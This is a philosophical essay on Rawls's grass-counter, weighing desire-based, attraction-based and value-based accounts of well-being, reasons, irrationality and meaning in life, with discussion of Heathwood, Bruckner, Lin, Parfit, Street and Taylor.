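Heathwood later accepted a restriction on which desires count, though not one based on what a desire is about. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), he separates two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to get. In the other sense, which Heathwood calls genuine attraction, the thing appeals to him and he views it with at least some enthusiasm. In an example Heathwood takes from Justin Gosling, a man longs to go for a walk but freely chooses to spend the afternoon with a depressed acquaintance instead. The visit is what he most wants in the behavioural sense, but it does not appeal to him at all. According to Heathwood, only desires in the sense of genuine attraction affect how well a person's life goes.

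The distinction matters most for compulsions. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he has no interest in music or news and takes no pleasure in turning the knob. Heathwood thinks that turning on radios does this man no good, because he wants to do it only in the behavioural sense. A compulsive grass-counter might similarly be unable to pass a lawn without counting its blades, yet never look forward to doing so. If we measured the strength of his desire by what he chooses, Lukas's formula would imply that he was doing very well, while Heathwood's theory implies that the counting does him no good.

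Heathwood treats Parfit's imaginary drug addict in the same way. He holds that the daily injection does not benefit the addict if it has no appeal for him. If it does appeal to him and has no bad effects, Heathwood accepts that he benefits, even if he wishes he were not addicted. Heathwood compares this to introducing someone to a new hobby that they come to love. Parfit instead counted only preferences about a life as a whole, so he and Heathwood disagree about a grass-counter who loves every hour of counting but would rather have been a different sort of person.

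Heathwood's theory also deals with the joyless counter, who wants to count but gets no enjoyment from it. In a note, Heathwood says that someone who is attracted to a thing and believes that it is happening *thereby* takes pleasure in it. His main argument does not depend on this claim, but if it is true, a joyless counter who knows that he is counting cannot be attracted to counting. His desire to count is then a desire only in the behavioural sense, so a desire theorist can agree with the critics that counting does him no good.

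A theory of this kind may exclude too much. Heathwood considers a being that excels at chess and always tries to win, but finds nothing appealing. It would win the way the chess computer Deep Blue did, and would not mind losing. Heathwood concludes that neither winning nor anything else could benefit it. This seems right for something indifferent to the result, but it is less obvious for a joyless man who has spent a year trying to count a million blades of grass and finally does it. Heathwood would have to say either that the man felt some satisfaction or that he gained nothing from succeeding.

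In *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life*, Alisabeth Ayars divides desires into attractions and aversions, and argues that acting from attraction adds to a good life in a way that acting from aversion does not. This would separate Rawls's man from the neurotic who counts grass to avoid people, even if the two spend their days identically. In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Daniel Pallies gives pleasure and displeasure a central role in well-being, but denies that they are the only things that are good or bad for us.

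Heathwood's restriction does not help critics who object to the grass-counter in Rawls's original example. It excludes people who are not really drawn to what they do, but counting does appeal to the grass-counter, and the critics' complaint is that he is drawn to the wrong thing.

### Explaining the appeal

Bruckner concedes more to the critics, agreeing that a quirky desire calls for an explanation and that satisfying it does no good if the person has none to give. Under his "minimal accountability condition", satisfying a desire contributes to someone's well-being if and only if that person could, if asked, describe the object in a way that lets other people understand what he or she sees in it. He takes the idea of such a description, a "desirability characterization", from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who used the example of a man who wants a saucer of mud.

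Bruckner begins with a woman who wants to sit on her deck and watch the sunset. We ask her why. If she says that the colours are gorgeous, or that it is a pleasant way to end a hectic day, we can see what appeals to her and have no reason to doubt that it is good for her. But she might say that her parents brought her up to watch the sunset and that she supposes it is now a habit. We would then ask whether she finds anything good about it. If she can't think of anything, Bruckner says, either she is confused about what she wants or watching the sunset does not benefit her, any more than always tying her left shoe before her right would.

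Bruckner then applies the same standard to the grass-counter. We seldom ask people why they watch sunsets, because we can easily supply the answer ourselves, but we have to ask the man why he counts grass. He might reply that counting is soothing, like walking on a beach, or that the blades look identical until one starts to count them and he loves discovering how they differ. Bruckner holds that either answer is enough to show that counting is good for the man.

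In explaining his desire, the person has to say what is good about the activity, not merely what caused him to want it. If a drug always makes someone want to count, mentioning the drug explains the desire but not what he sees in counting. His explanation must also make sense to outsiders. Bruckner gives the example of a cult member who wants to drink poison and can say only that the leader told him to, which would satisfy only another member. Outsiders do not have to share the desire, since a clumsy man who hates repairing things can still understand why somebody else enjoys being a mechanic.

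Naming an attractive quality isn't always enough to explain a desire. If someone wants to operate a jackhammer because it is relaxing, we will want to know how anything so loud and violent could relax him. The grass-counter can explain how counting relaxes him by comparing it to breathing deeply, or to closing one's eyes and counting to ten.

The answer "I like it" is therefore difficult to assess. Bruckner accepts it from a customer who orders chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla, because everyone knows what it is to enjoy a flavour, and from a fan of heavy metal, who need not be able to analyse the music. But if a man says he "just likes" counting blades of grass, meaning that he feels drawn to it for no reason he can give, Bruckner thinks the man has explained nothing and that counting does him no good. Even "it gives me pleasure" may not be enough of an explanation. Anscombe imagined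 someone who wants a pin for the pleasure of it, and thought we would need some idea of how having a pin could give pleasure.

Rawls says only that his man enjoys counting, which is not enough to decide whether the man meets Bruckner's condition. The comparison with the beach is less natural for the grass-counter than for most people, because he has never enjoyed walking on one. He could still refer to what other people enjoy, as Bruckner's icicle enthusiast does when he compares his project to bowling. A man clever enough to solve hard mathematical problems could probably find a comparison that worked.

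### What Bruckner takes from Rawls

Bruckner complains that critics of the desire theory ignore Rawls's original paragraph. Rawls used the example to argue that counting grass *would* be good for the man, but these critics treat it as obvious that it would not. Bruckner finds this surprising, because the details in Rawls make the man easier to understand.

The complaint is fair against critics who mention the grass-counter in half a sentence, though Parfit at least includes his mathematical talent. As Bruckner says, the talent makes him seem less alien, but it does not explain why counting appeals to him.

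Bruckner also departs from Rawls, as he acknowledges. Rawls requires only that a rational plan for the man would centre on counting, while Bruckner also requires that the man be able to account for his desire. The two would disagree about a man who still chose to count after careful and fully informed reflection, but could not say what was good about it. Bruckner regards this as an advantage of his condition over tests based on full information, which such a desire would pass.

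Bruckner concludes only that a grass-counter who meets the accountability condition, because counting soothes him, gets *some* good from it. Similarly, a smoker who enjoys cigarettes can make her desire intelligible, so on his view smoking does her some good, even if the damage to her health makes it bad for her overall. His argument answers critics who say that counting contributes nothing, as he intended, but not a critic who says only that counting does the man less good than being close to her children does a mother. The accountability condition determines which desires count, but it provides no way to rank counting grass against spending time with one's children.

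### Lin's objection

Eden Lin accepts most of Bruckner's verdicts but rejects his explanation of them. In *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* (2016), Lin argues that a desire is relevant to a person's well-being if, only if, and *because* something about its object attracts that person. On his view, the ability to describe the attraction is not part of what makes the desire relevant.

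We can see the appeal of this by imagining two grass-counters who find counting equally soothing. One can describe it beautifully, while the other can say only that it is nice. It is hard to believe that the first man's eloquence is part of what makes counting good for him. His description helps us find out that he benefits, but he would seem to benefit just as much if he never gave it.

Bruckner's condition requires only that people *could* answer, so it already allows for those whom nobody asks. But Lin can also object to requiring the ability. If the man benefits because counting soothes him, his ability to tell us so seems to be a separate fact about him, which we might use as evidence.

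Bruckner and Wolf (2018), in *Belief, Desire, and Giving and Asking for Reasons*, reply that the ability is not a further fact. They analyse desire using conceptual role semantics, the view that the content of a thought or sentence depends on its role in reasoning, including what would justify it and what follows from it. They argue that Lin's account and Bruckner's pick out the same desires because of what it is to have a desire. In their view, Lin has restated Bruckner's account in an illuminating way rather than replaced it.

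If they are right, we cannot separate the soothed man's desire from his capacity to give a reason for it. This fits Bruckner's earlier suggestion that a woman who can find nothing good about the sunset may be confused about what she wants. But the reply depends on a demanding view of desire. Many people will think that a creature can be drawn to something without being able to exchange reasons. Even if adults who had the desire always had the capacity too, Lin could still ask which of them explains the benefit, since it might be only one.

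### Infants and the tongue-tied

Infants are an obvious difficulty for Bruckner. A hungry baby wants milk and benefits from getting it, but can't say what is good about it. Bruckner replies that his account covers only normal adults, because what is good for a thing depends on the kind of thing it is. He has no theory of well-being for dogs or trees either, though they too can do well or badly. Lin's account seems simpler here, since a baby can be attracted to milk without being able to describe it.

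In other work, Lin objects to some theories on which a person's good depends on what that person believes is good for him. It would be incredible, he argues, if things that had always benefited a child stopped benefiting her as soon as she could form such beliefs but had none about those things. Bruckner thinks his own view avoids this problem, because when a child becomes able to reflect and speak, whatever was good for her remains so if she still wants it and could explain its appeal if asked.

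The proviso creates a problem. Suppose a toddler loves running her hands over the lawn and picking blades of grass one by one. At six she loves it just as much and can explain why she likes swimming and stories, but when her father asks about the grass, she has nothing to say. Bruckner's account seems to imply that playing with grass was good for her but stopped being good for her once she learned to explain her other pleasures.

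Bruckner reaches a similar result for inarticulate adults. He classes a person who can never explain any of her desires with infants, and his account does not apply to her. It does apply to someone who can explain most of her desires but not why she walks on the beach. Someone who could only observe her might notice that she finds other walks relaxing and infer that she likes the beach for the same reason. In conversation, we could suggest this reason to her, and she would only have to agree. But if she can neither offer a reason nor confirm or deny the ones we suggest, Bruckner concludes that the walk is not good for her.

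So a woman who can explain nothing may still benefit from the beach, in whatever way infants do, but a woman who can explain everything except the beach's appeal does not. Suppose the second woman comes home calmer and happier every time. Most people would say that the walk did her good and that she was bad at talking about it. Lin's account allows us to say this, as long as something about the beach attracts her. This also casts doubt on whether the two accounts always give the same verdict.

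They may still agree about the man who "just likes" counting grass. If something about counting attracts him and he can't put it into words, he is like the woman on the beach. But Bruckner describes a man whose attraction has nothing to do with pleasure or any other feature of counting. It is then unclear what about counting attracts him, so he may fail Lin's test too.

### A fluent but false account

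A grass-counter could also give an intelligible but false description of what appeals to him about counting. Bruckner considers a man who wants to drink powdered rhino horn because he believes it cures sexual dysfunction, and a woman who wants to watch the sunset because she loves loud things. We understand both explanations, but rhino horn is not a cure and sunsets make no sound. Bruckner therefore requires the description to be correct. A man who counted grass because he wrongly thought each blade hummed at its own pitch would not meet this requirement.

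A harder case is someone who describes the activity correctly but misstates why he does it. Suppose counting grass is mildly soothing, and a man says he counts for that reason. In fact he hardly notices the calm, and counts because he is afraid of people. His description of counting is still correct, and we can understand why somebody would want to do something soothing.

Bruckner can still reject this account, because he requires a description that shows what the man himself sees in counting, and this one does not. But to apply that requirement, we have to know what actually attracts the man to counting, since his description helps his case only if it is accurate. This supports Lin's view that the attraction comes first and the description matters as a report of it.

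A false answer also does not prove that the man lacks a true one. He might, for example, be too embarrassed to admit that he loves the smell of cut grass. Bruckner's condition concerns what a person *could* say, so the man might meet it even if he lies to everyone who asks.

### Intelligible but worthless

A referee for Bruckner's article raised a more basic problem. The referee wrote that critics think counting grass is a waste of time, and that getting something worthless is not in itself good for someone "even if we can see why they want it". On this account, critics do not deny that we could understand why a man would count grass, since he might do it for pleasure.

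Bruckner answers that these are the same charge. If the man counts for the delight of noticing small differences, then counting has a point and is not a waste of time. Counting is also not merely a means to the delight. When someone walks in the park for pleasure, the pleasure is usually part of the walk, not something that follows it. Bruckner thinks counting can be good in itself for the man in the same way.

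Although this may suggest that pleasure alone explains the benefit, Bruckner denies it, using an example from his own marriage. He and his wife wanted not to wash dishes by hand, and were delighted when they bought a dishwasher. The delight wore off, but he says they are still better off without the chore. A hedonist can easily reply that they would find washing up unpleasant and the machine spares them from it. A better test would be a grass-counter who no longer enjoyed counting but still wanted to do it, and it is much less clear that he would benefit.

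Bruckner also denies that his account depends on a list of objectively worthwhile things, such as beauty and relaxation. He points out that a man might explain his wish to microwave cats by saying that the smell is interesting. We can understand his wish, but microwaving cats is not worth doing on any objective theory. The example separates Bruckner's view from an objective theory, but it also strengthens the referee's case. If we can understand a desire without thinking its object worthwhile, then the fact that we understand the grass-counter does not show that counting is worthwhile.

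Bruckner also replies that critics cannot simply assume that counting is worthless. A hedonist who assumed that nothing unpleasant could benefit anyone would not have refuted the view that virtue is good for us. This is reasonable, but critics may be reporting their judgment about a particular man rather than assuming a theory. Bruckner, like Rawls, accepts that such judgments can count against a theory, but he asks people to reconsider their judgment after hearing what the man has to say.

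How far critics should change their minds depends on the reasons the grass-counter gives. If he says that counting calms him and that he loves how the blades differ, it is hard to keep insisting that he gets nothing from it. If he says he wants to reach a million because nobody in his town has done it, we can understand that too, but a critic could reasonably doubt that reaching the number would do him any good.

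## Whether the aim is irrational or the man disordered

Someone who accepts that counting grass does the man some good may still feel that something is wrong with him. People often express this by calling him irrational or crazy, but those words can refer to at least five different criticisms, each of which would need different evidence.

| Charge | What a critic would have to show | Could he still reason flawlessly? |
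|---|---|---|
| He reasons badly | A false belief, a faulty inference, or a plan that defeats his own aims | No |
| He has no reason to count | Nothing about counting, or about his attitude to it, speaks in its favour | Yes |
| Nobody can understand his aim | Neither he nor anyone else can say what he sees in it | Yes |
| He is ill | Something in his mind is not working properly | Yes, if the illness affects only what he enjoys |
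| He is unlucky in his nature | People with other natures can have better lives than he can | Yes |

More ordinary cases show that one of these charges can apply without the others. A botanist may have excellent reasons to count the grass in a sample plot, and then reason badly by dividing her total by the wrong area. A woman born without a sense of smell is unlucky, but nobody would call her irrational for taking no interest in roses. We can understand why a gambler wants one more bet and still think he has strong reasons to go home.

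Rawls's tests of an aim do not show that the grass-counter reasons badly. We can understand his aim if he could tell us enough about it, and many grass-counters could. Warren Quinn's man who turns on radios is a better example of a desire with no apparent good in it, since Rawls's man at least enjoys counting. Most of the philosophical dispute is therefore about whether the grass-counter has any reason to count, or enough reason to devote his life to it.

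### Reasons that come from the object

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, divides theories of reasons into two groups. On desire-based theories, all our reasons for acting come from what we want. In one version, we have a reason to do something if it might help fulfil one of our present desires. In another, we have a reason to do it if we would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and deliberating. On value-based theories, reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. Parfit accepts a value-based theory on which desires themselves never provide reasons. Similarly, according to Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, T. M. Scanlon tried to show that desires never or almost never provide reasons.

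Both desire-based versions imply that the grass-counter has a reason to count, because he wants to count now and would presumably still be motivated to do so after careful thought. A value-based theorist has to look at what is good about counting. If a woman wants to learn first aid, her reason is that first aid can save lives, and she would have that reason even if she did not want to learn. It is hard to find a comparable fact that would give the man a reason to count 18,000 blades of grass.

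Parfit uses the distinction to explain why so many people believe that desires provide reasons. Most of what we want is in some way worth achieving, so both kinds of theory usually imply that we have a reason to pursue it. They disagree about what the reason is, and often about how strong it is. Suppose a man's desire to count grass is nine times as strong as his desire to visit his sister in hospital. On most desire-based theories, he has far more reason to count. On a value-based theory, his reasons depend on how worthwhile each activity is, so he should probably visit his sister.

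The two sides disagree most deeply about desires themselves. Parfit thinks we can have reasons to *want* things, and that desire-based theories cannot recognise or explain these reasons. A desire-based theorist can tell the man that he has chosen a poor way to count, or that counting interferes with something else he wants. But she cannot tell him that he has no reason to want to count, except by pointing to his other desires.

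Desires can still matter indirectly on Parfit's view. When we want something, getting it may give us pleasure, and not getting it may distress or distract us. These facts give us reasons, even though the desire does not. So Parfit's theory, like desire-based theories, seems to imply that Rawls's man, who gets pleasure only from counting, has a reason to count.

The claim that a grass-counter has *no* reason to count therefore fits only a man who gets no enjoyment from it. A value-based theorist can make a weaker claim about Rawls's man, that he does not have enough reason to spend most of his life counting. To support it, she has to name something he has more reason to do. Parfit's retelling offers a strong candidate, because the man in it could make great progress in useful applied mathematics. Rawls's man also solves difficult problems for paying clients, but we do not know whether the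 solutions do much for anyone else.

### Irrational or only mistaken

Even if the man has more reason to do mathematics, counting grass may not be irrational. Parfit holds that our reasons depend on the facts, while the rationality of our desires and acts depends on our beliefs. In his example, Parfit falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, so it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to.

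Rawls's man has no false belief of this kind. Parfit says that when people know the relevant facts, what they have most reason to do is also what it is most rational for them to do. So if the man knows the facts and has most reason to do mathematics, counting grass is not the most rational thing for him to do, however coherent his plan. Parfit was also willing to call some final ends irrational. *Against Subjectivism*, a summary of his arguments, attributes to him the view that desires can be irrational just as beliefs can.

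Scanlon uses "irrational" more narrowly in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), reserving it for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgments about their reasons. A grass-counter who judged that he had excellent reason to count might be wrong about that without being irrational. He would be irrational if he judged that he ought to stop and still intended to carry on.

Scanlon's usage seems better suited to the grass-counter. Calling someone irrational suggests that he could see his mistake if he thought harder, and this man may already have thought as hard as anyone could ask. But if he has more reason to do mathematics than to count grass, he should do mathematics, whether or not we call him irrational.

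### Liking it and wanting it

Sobel's article also discusses Parfit's later book *On What Matters*, in which Parfit distinguishes liking from wanting. We like or dislike a sensation while we are having it, and Parfit thinks we have no reasons for these reactions, so a person who hates the taste of coriander is not overlooking a reason to like it. Desires can be about the future, and we can have reasons for them. For example, we all have reason to want not to be in agony.

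The grass-counter may have three attitudes that are easy to confuse. He likes how counting feels, he wants that feeling, and he may also want to count for its own sake. On Parfit's view, his liking is not open to rational criticism, and he has a good reason to want the feeling because he likes it. Only the desire to count for its own sake seems open to such criticism, and that desire might explain very little of how he spends his day.

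Some of the grass-counter's pleasure may not count as liking in Parfit's sense. Parfit is writing about sensations, such as tastes and pains, but part of the pleasure of counting a square correctly comes from believing that the count is right. If the man enjoys this because he thinks an accurate total is an important achievement, a critic can object that it is not important.

### The argument from agony

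Parfit's favourite argument against subjectivism, the family of views that includes desire-based theories, is about pain. He thinks we plainly have reason now to avoid future agony. But someone might have no present desire, even after informed deliberation, that avoiding the agony would serve. Subjectivists must say that this person has no reason now to avoid it, so Parfit rejects subjectivism.

Sobel accepts that everyone has reason to avoid agony, but he thinks subjectivists can explain why. In his view, they should say that our attitudes give us reasons when we are accurately informed about what their objects are like. Someone in agony knows exactly what it is like, so his dislike of it should count. It is harder to explain why a dislike he will feel next week gives him a reason today. Parfit allows subjectivists to appeal only to desires that a person has now or would have now after deliberation,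 and Sobel replies that this is a surprisingly narrow definition of subjectivism.

Even if the argument succeeds, it has little bearing on the grass-counter. It would show that subjectivists recognise too few reasons, because they leave out everyone's reason to avoid agony, whereas the usual complaint about the grass-counter is that subjectivists recognise too many. A philosopher could believe that everyone has a reason to avoid agony, but that all our other reasons, including the grass-counter's reason to count grass, depend on what we want.

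Another of Parfit's arguments, the All or Nothing Argument, comes closer to the complaint. Parfit claims that either all desires provide reasons or none do. If they all do, a person who wanted to be in agony for its own sake would have a reason to be in agony. Since that is absurd, Parfit concludes that no desires provide reasons, including the desire to count grass.

Subjectivists can reply that only some desires provide reasons, and use Sobel's condition about accurate information to identify which ones do. A person who wants to be in agony may not properly appreciate what agony is like, and would perhaps want it to stop as soon as it began. The grass-counter has spent thousands of hours counting, so he knows what counting is like. A subjectivist who excluded the desire for agony as uninformed could not exclude the desire to count for the same reason.

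Parfit also sometimes suggests that the theories of Rawls, Brandt and the British philosopher Bernard Williams are disguised tautologies. Suppose "good for him" means "what he would choose after careful reflection". Then in saying that counting is good for the man, Rawls tells us only that the man would choose it, and the man could still ask whether he has any reason to. This is a fair worry about a definition, but it matters less to Rawls if he needs only a workable account of what people would choose. In that case, though, we cannot use his conclusion about the grass-counter as evidence that the man has a reason to count.

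### Reasons that depend on attitudes

The American philosopher Sharon Street defends the opposing view that reasons are attitude-dependent, meaning that what a person has reason to do always depends on that person's own evaluative point of view. Her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* is about people she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose strange values are consistent with one another and do not rest on any factual mistake. Philosophers often use such people as decisive counterexamples to attitude-dependence, because it seems obvious that the eccentrics have no reason to do what they coherently want to do.

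Street replies that we have to imagine these people "in full and accurate depth" (quoted in Bruckner) before our intuitions about them have any philosophical relevance. She argues that once we fill in the details, we will always either see that the strange values really do give the person reasons or find that we cannot conceive of such a person. Neither result would harm her view, since a person we cannot conceive of is not a counterexample.

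Rawls's paragraph leaves out many details that affect whether we believe the man has a reason to count. It is much easier to believe if he wakes up eager to start, and if he is upset when a dog runs across a half-counted square but later laughs about it and goes back to his place. If he never minds losing his place, would not cross the road to reach a better lawn and feels nothing when he misses a month, we would have trouble saying in what sense he values counting, and we would not have imagined a devoted grass-counter.

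A third result seems possible. Someone might imagine the man thoroughly, sympathise with him, and still judge that he has too little reason to spend his life this way. Street can say that this judgment expresses the values of the person making it. A realist, who believes some reasons do not depend on anyone's attitudes, will say that it may simply be true. Imagining the man in more detail will not show which of them is right.

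If the grass-counter's reasons turn out to be real, that does not clearly favour Street either. The details that make the eager counter sympathetic are mostly about his enjoyment, and Parfit agrees that enjoyment provides a reason. To support Street over Parfit, we would have to imagine the joyless counter fully and find that he still seems to have a reason to count.

Street's conclusion is also about reasons, and Bruckner thinks inferences between reasons and well-being are treacherous. Even if the grass-counter's values give him a reason to count, it does not follow that counting benefits him.

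Philosophers who tie reasons to attitudes also disagree about which attitudes matter. Marko Jurjako appeals to those of an idealised version of the agent. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, objects that a simpler subjectivism can solve the puzzle that led Jurjako to idealise. The choice matters for people who would change their minds if they were better informed. Rawls's man probably would not, so both accounts give him a reason to count blades of grass.

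### Pain on future Tuesdays

The paper's title refers to a man imagined by Parfit who cares about his future pain in the usual way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday, even if he knew he would regret it. He may be right about how much each operation will hurt. Parfit thinks his preference is irrational because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is.

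Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), explains that Street distinguishes two ways of imagining this man. In one, he starts to care about the pain when Tuesday begins. His earlier self has plotted to make him suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to escape. It is almost as if a new person took over his body once a week, so we may be reacting to what one person does to another rather than to an irrational preference.

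In the other case, the man remains indifferent on Tuesday itself. Street names him Indy and supposes that he feels detached from pain on Tuesdays, like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. Perhaps he does not suffer in the ordinary way. If so, it makes sense for him to schedule operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell objects that Indy's indifference to pain on Tuesdays depends on how the pain feels, not on the date. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might one day notice that he no longer minded pain, and infer that it was Tuesday. Chappell thinks we should instead imagine a man for whom pain feels the same every day, and who disregards some of it only because of the date.

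Chappell proposes a test using an experience machine, an imaginary device that can give a person any experience. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. His usual detachment won't protect him on Tuesday, because the machine will make him believe it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell says, he only seemed reasonable before. Street could reply that we do not understand a man who would choose Tuesday well enough to judge him. But Chappell has told us what the man believes, what he will feel and what he prefers, and it is not obvious what else we need to know.

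We could learn more about the grass-counter from a similar test. Suppose a park replaces its turf with artificial grass that looks and feels real, and two men enjoy counting it as much as real grass. One is happy with the artificial grass because he wants enjoyment, as most of us do, and happens to get it from counting blades. The other insists on real grass simply because it is grass, even though counting it gives him no more pleasure.

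The second man's preference seems as arbitrary as indifference to Tuesdays, but it is harder to call irrational when he does not suffer for it. We might change our minds if he chose an hour of severe toothache every day to avoid counting artificial blades. This suggests that Parfit's man seems irrational partly because of how much he is willing to suffer. Rawls's grass-counter does not have to suffer for his hobby, so we can condemn the choice of Tuesday without condemning the grass-counter.

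### The coherent Caligula

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines a more disturbing eccentric, an ideally coherent Caligula who, like the Roman emperor, tortures people for fun. Street accepts that such a person is possible and that he could have conclusive reasons to torture people. Many people will think this refutes her view, because they believe his victims' suffering gives him a reason to stop whether or not he cares about it.

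According to a reader's comment under the blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, part of Street's reply is to ask us to set aside our intuitions about strictly *moral* reasons, which may differ from what a person has reason to do overall. We could then say that Caligula acts immorally while denying that this gives him a reason to stop. The commenter points out that if Caligula's acts are immoral whatever anyone's attitudes are, moral truths might not depend on attitudes even though reasons do.

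Someone can hold that reasons depend on a person's point of view and still reject this result about Caligula. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that certain moral judgments are true from every possible point of view. If she is right, Caligula has a reason not to torture people even if he does not recognise it. But this gives the grass-counter no reason to stop counting, because he is not wronging anybody.

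We may also be less entitled to confidence about hobbies than about torture. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) reviews experiments that asked people whether, when two parties disagree about an issue, at least one must be mistaken. Answering yes suggests that a person regards the issue as objective. The experiments support the common view that people regard moral judgments as more objective than judgments of taste, though answers also vary among moral issues. In a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues, participants treated the acceptability of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective in 60 to 85 per cent of cases. For first-trimester abortion, which most participants also classed as a moral issue, the figure was 15 per cent.

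These results do not establish which questions have objective answers, and Hopster's examples do not include hobbies. But if people's confidence varies this much across moral questions, a critic should not assume that someone certain about Caligula will be equally certain about a man counting grass. Someone who says the grass-counter is wasting his life may be expressing something closer to a taste.

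### Neurosis, illness and natural defect

If the man is neurotic, as Rawls suggests, that would explain how he began to count but would not settle what he wants now. The philosopher Donald Hubin imagines a person who turns on taps to get a cool drink and comes to associate the two so strongly that she wants to turn on taps for its own sake. Her thirst caused the new desire but is no longer her reason for having it.

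A critic who calls the man ill has to show more than an unusual desire with an unhappy history. Definitions of mental disorder commonly require that something in a person's mind is not working properly, and that this distresses him or makes it hard for him to live his life. As far as we know, Rawls's man is not distressed, and he supports himself by difficult work. A critic could say that being unable to enjoy anything else is harm enough. Inability to enjoy things is a familiar symptom of depression, but people with depression often miss pleasures they used to have. Rawls does not say that his man misses anything, and he gives far too little information for a diagnosis.

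Readers may also think of autism, since intense and narrow interests are among the features clinicians look for in diagnosing it. But such an interest is not enough for a diagnosis, and many people who are not autistic have one. Surveys can compare the satisfaction of people with and without intense interests, and measure how much time people give to those interests. If the most absorbed people were also content, that would be evidence against the assumption that a narrow passion makes a person miserable. But a survey could not easily show whether the interest made people content or contented people found more time for it. It would also provide little evidence about a man with only one pleasure, because most people with a consuming interest enjoy other things too.

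The British philosopher Philippa Foot offers a way to call someone defective without claiming that he is distressed. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argues that we judge a living thing by what members of its species need to live well. An oak with shallow roots is defective because oaks need deep ones to stay upright. A wolf that eats with the pack but does not hunt with it is defective too, even if it is well fed. Foot thinks we can assess a person's character and choices in the same general way.

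Human beings depend on one another for care, learning and company, so on a view like Foot's the grass-counter's indifference to people looks like a defect. This resembles Kraut's later view that people flourish by exercising their natural powers. But Foot is judging whether the man is a good specimen of a human being, and someone could accept her judgment without agreeing that he is badly off. Foot also regards acting on good reasons as part of human goodness, so she might not grant that a man who ignored them was reasoning flawlessly.

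He may not be defective even by this standard. Unlike the idle wolf, which does not help its pack, he does useful work for his clients, and he may be perfectly honest with them. Human communities have also accepted hermits and scholars who prefer books to company. A critic would have to explain why each person needs to enjoy friendship, not only why human beings in general could not live well without it.

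### Bad luck

The critic may do better to call the man unlucky, which does not require any fault in his reasoning, aim or mental health. An objective theorist would call him unlucky because he cannot enjoy friendship or music. But people who tie a person's good to pleasure or desire can also think him unlucky, because he depends so heavily on one activity. On the 12-hour schedule imagined earlier, he would lose 720 hours of counting if snow covered the lawns for 60 days, and he would enjoy nothing else in the meantime. Severe hay fever or failing eyesight could permanently take away his only pleasure.

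The dispute about reasons would matter in practice if a doctor discovered a safe pill that let the grass-counter enjoy other things. Parfit could tell him that he had a reason to take it, because he would have more pleasures and depend less on the weather. On Street's view, his reasons would depend on what he valued. If he valued enjoyment, he would have much the same reason to take the pill. If he valued only counting grass, and the pill would tempt him away from the lawn, he might have a reason to refuse it.

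Rawls excludes the pill by supposing that no feasible treatment would change the man's nature. But his nature could have been harder to satisfy. Grass is common, and he can afford to spend most of the day counting it. A man whose only pleasure was winning Olympic medals would have a more admired ambition but, unless he was extraordinarily gifted, a much unhappier life.

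## Fulfilment, meaning and achievement in a trivial pursuit

Suppose the winters are mild, the grass-counter's eyesight holds, and he counts happily until he dies. Many people would still feel that his life lacked something, and they need not mean that he was badly off. Bruckner, who thinks counting can benefit such a man, says that the desire theory is not about what is good from the standpoint of a meaningful life. So a critic can accept that the man's life went well for him and still object that it had no meaning, or that he achieved nothing.

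### A Sisyphus who loves his stone

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill, watch it roll down and begin again, for ever. The American philosopher Richard Taylor uses him as a picture of a meaningless existence in *The Meaning of Life*, the last chapter of his 1970 book *Good and Evil*. Taylor thinks the picture is so bleak because nothing comes of the work, not because the work is hard. It would be no better if the stone were a pebble. If the stones stayed at the top and Sisyphus built them into a beautiful and lasting temple, his labour would have a point, even if someone doubted that it was worth the trouble.

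In another of Taylor's variations, the gods put a substance into Sisyphus that gives him an insatiable desire to roll stones, an afterthought Taylor calls both perverse and merciful. At first Taylor insists that this adds no meaning, since the stone still rolls back. But later in the chapter he imagines Sisyphus after the temple is complete, with nothing to do for eternity except look at it, and decides that this would be hell too. He concludes that the meaning worth having comes "from within us", from the will to do what we find ourselves doing.

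If Taylor is right, the grass-counter's life has as much meaning as anyone could want. His totals soon go out of date, but Taylor thinks most human accomplishments don't last either. People build a house and raise children who will build houses, and eventually weeds cover the ruins.

Taylor's argument about the temple has a gap, though. Sisyphus is bored because he has finished, whether or not the temple was worth building. He could start a second temple with as much zest as he ever had for rolling stones, and he would then have both something to do and a worthwhile result.

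The grass-counter also differs from this Sisyphus in ways that affect how we judge his contentment. The gods gave Sisyphus his desire, which would presumably have appalled his earlier self, whereas Rawls's man has no earlier self that we know of. Taylor describes an obsession that each climb appeases only for a moment, which sounds more like an itch than a pleasure, although he adds that Sisyphus feels as if he has entered heaven. Rawls stipulates that his man enjoys counting. Sisyphus must roll the stone whether he likes it or not, so the new desire spares him misery without taking away any opportunities. The grass-counter can leave the park whenever he wants, so we can sensibly ask what he might do instead.

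Taylor later changed his view, holding in *The Meaning of Life (III)*, a magazine article, that lives are meaningful only if they are creative. Moncavo (2020) attributes this position to a "second Taylor" and raises several objections to it. Plain counting does not meet Taylor's later condition, though a man who kept inventing new ways to count might meet it.

### Fulfilling an absurd nature

In his 1980 essay "Absurd Self-Fulfillment", the American philosopher Joel Feinberg held that a life can be absurd and still fulfil the person who lives it, and that this fulfilment can save it from being tragic. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Susan Wolf places the essay in a tradition going back to Aristotle, in which being fulfilled means roughly realising one's psychological nature.

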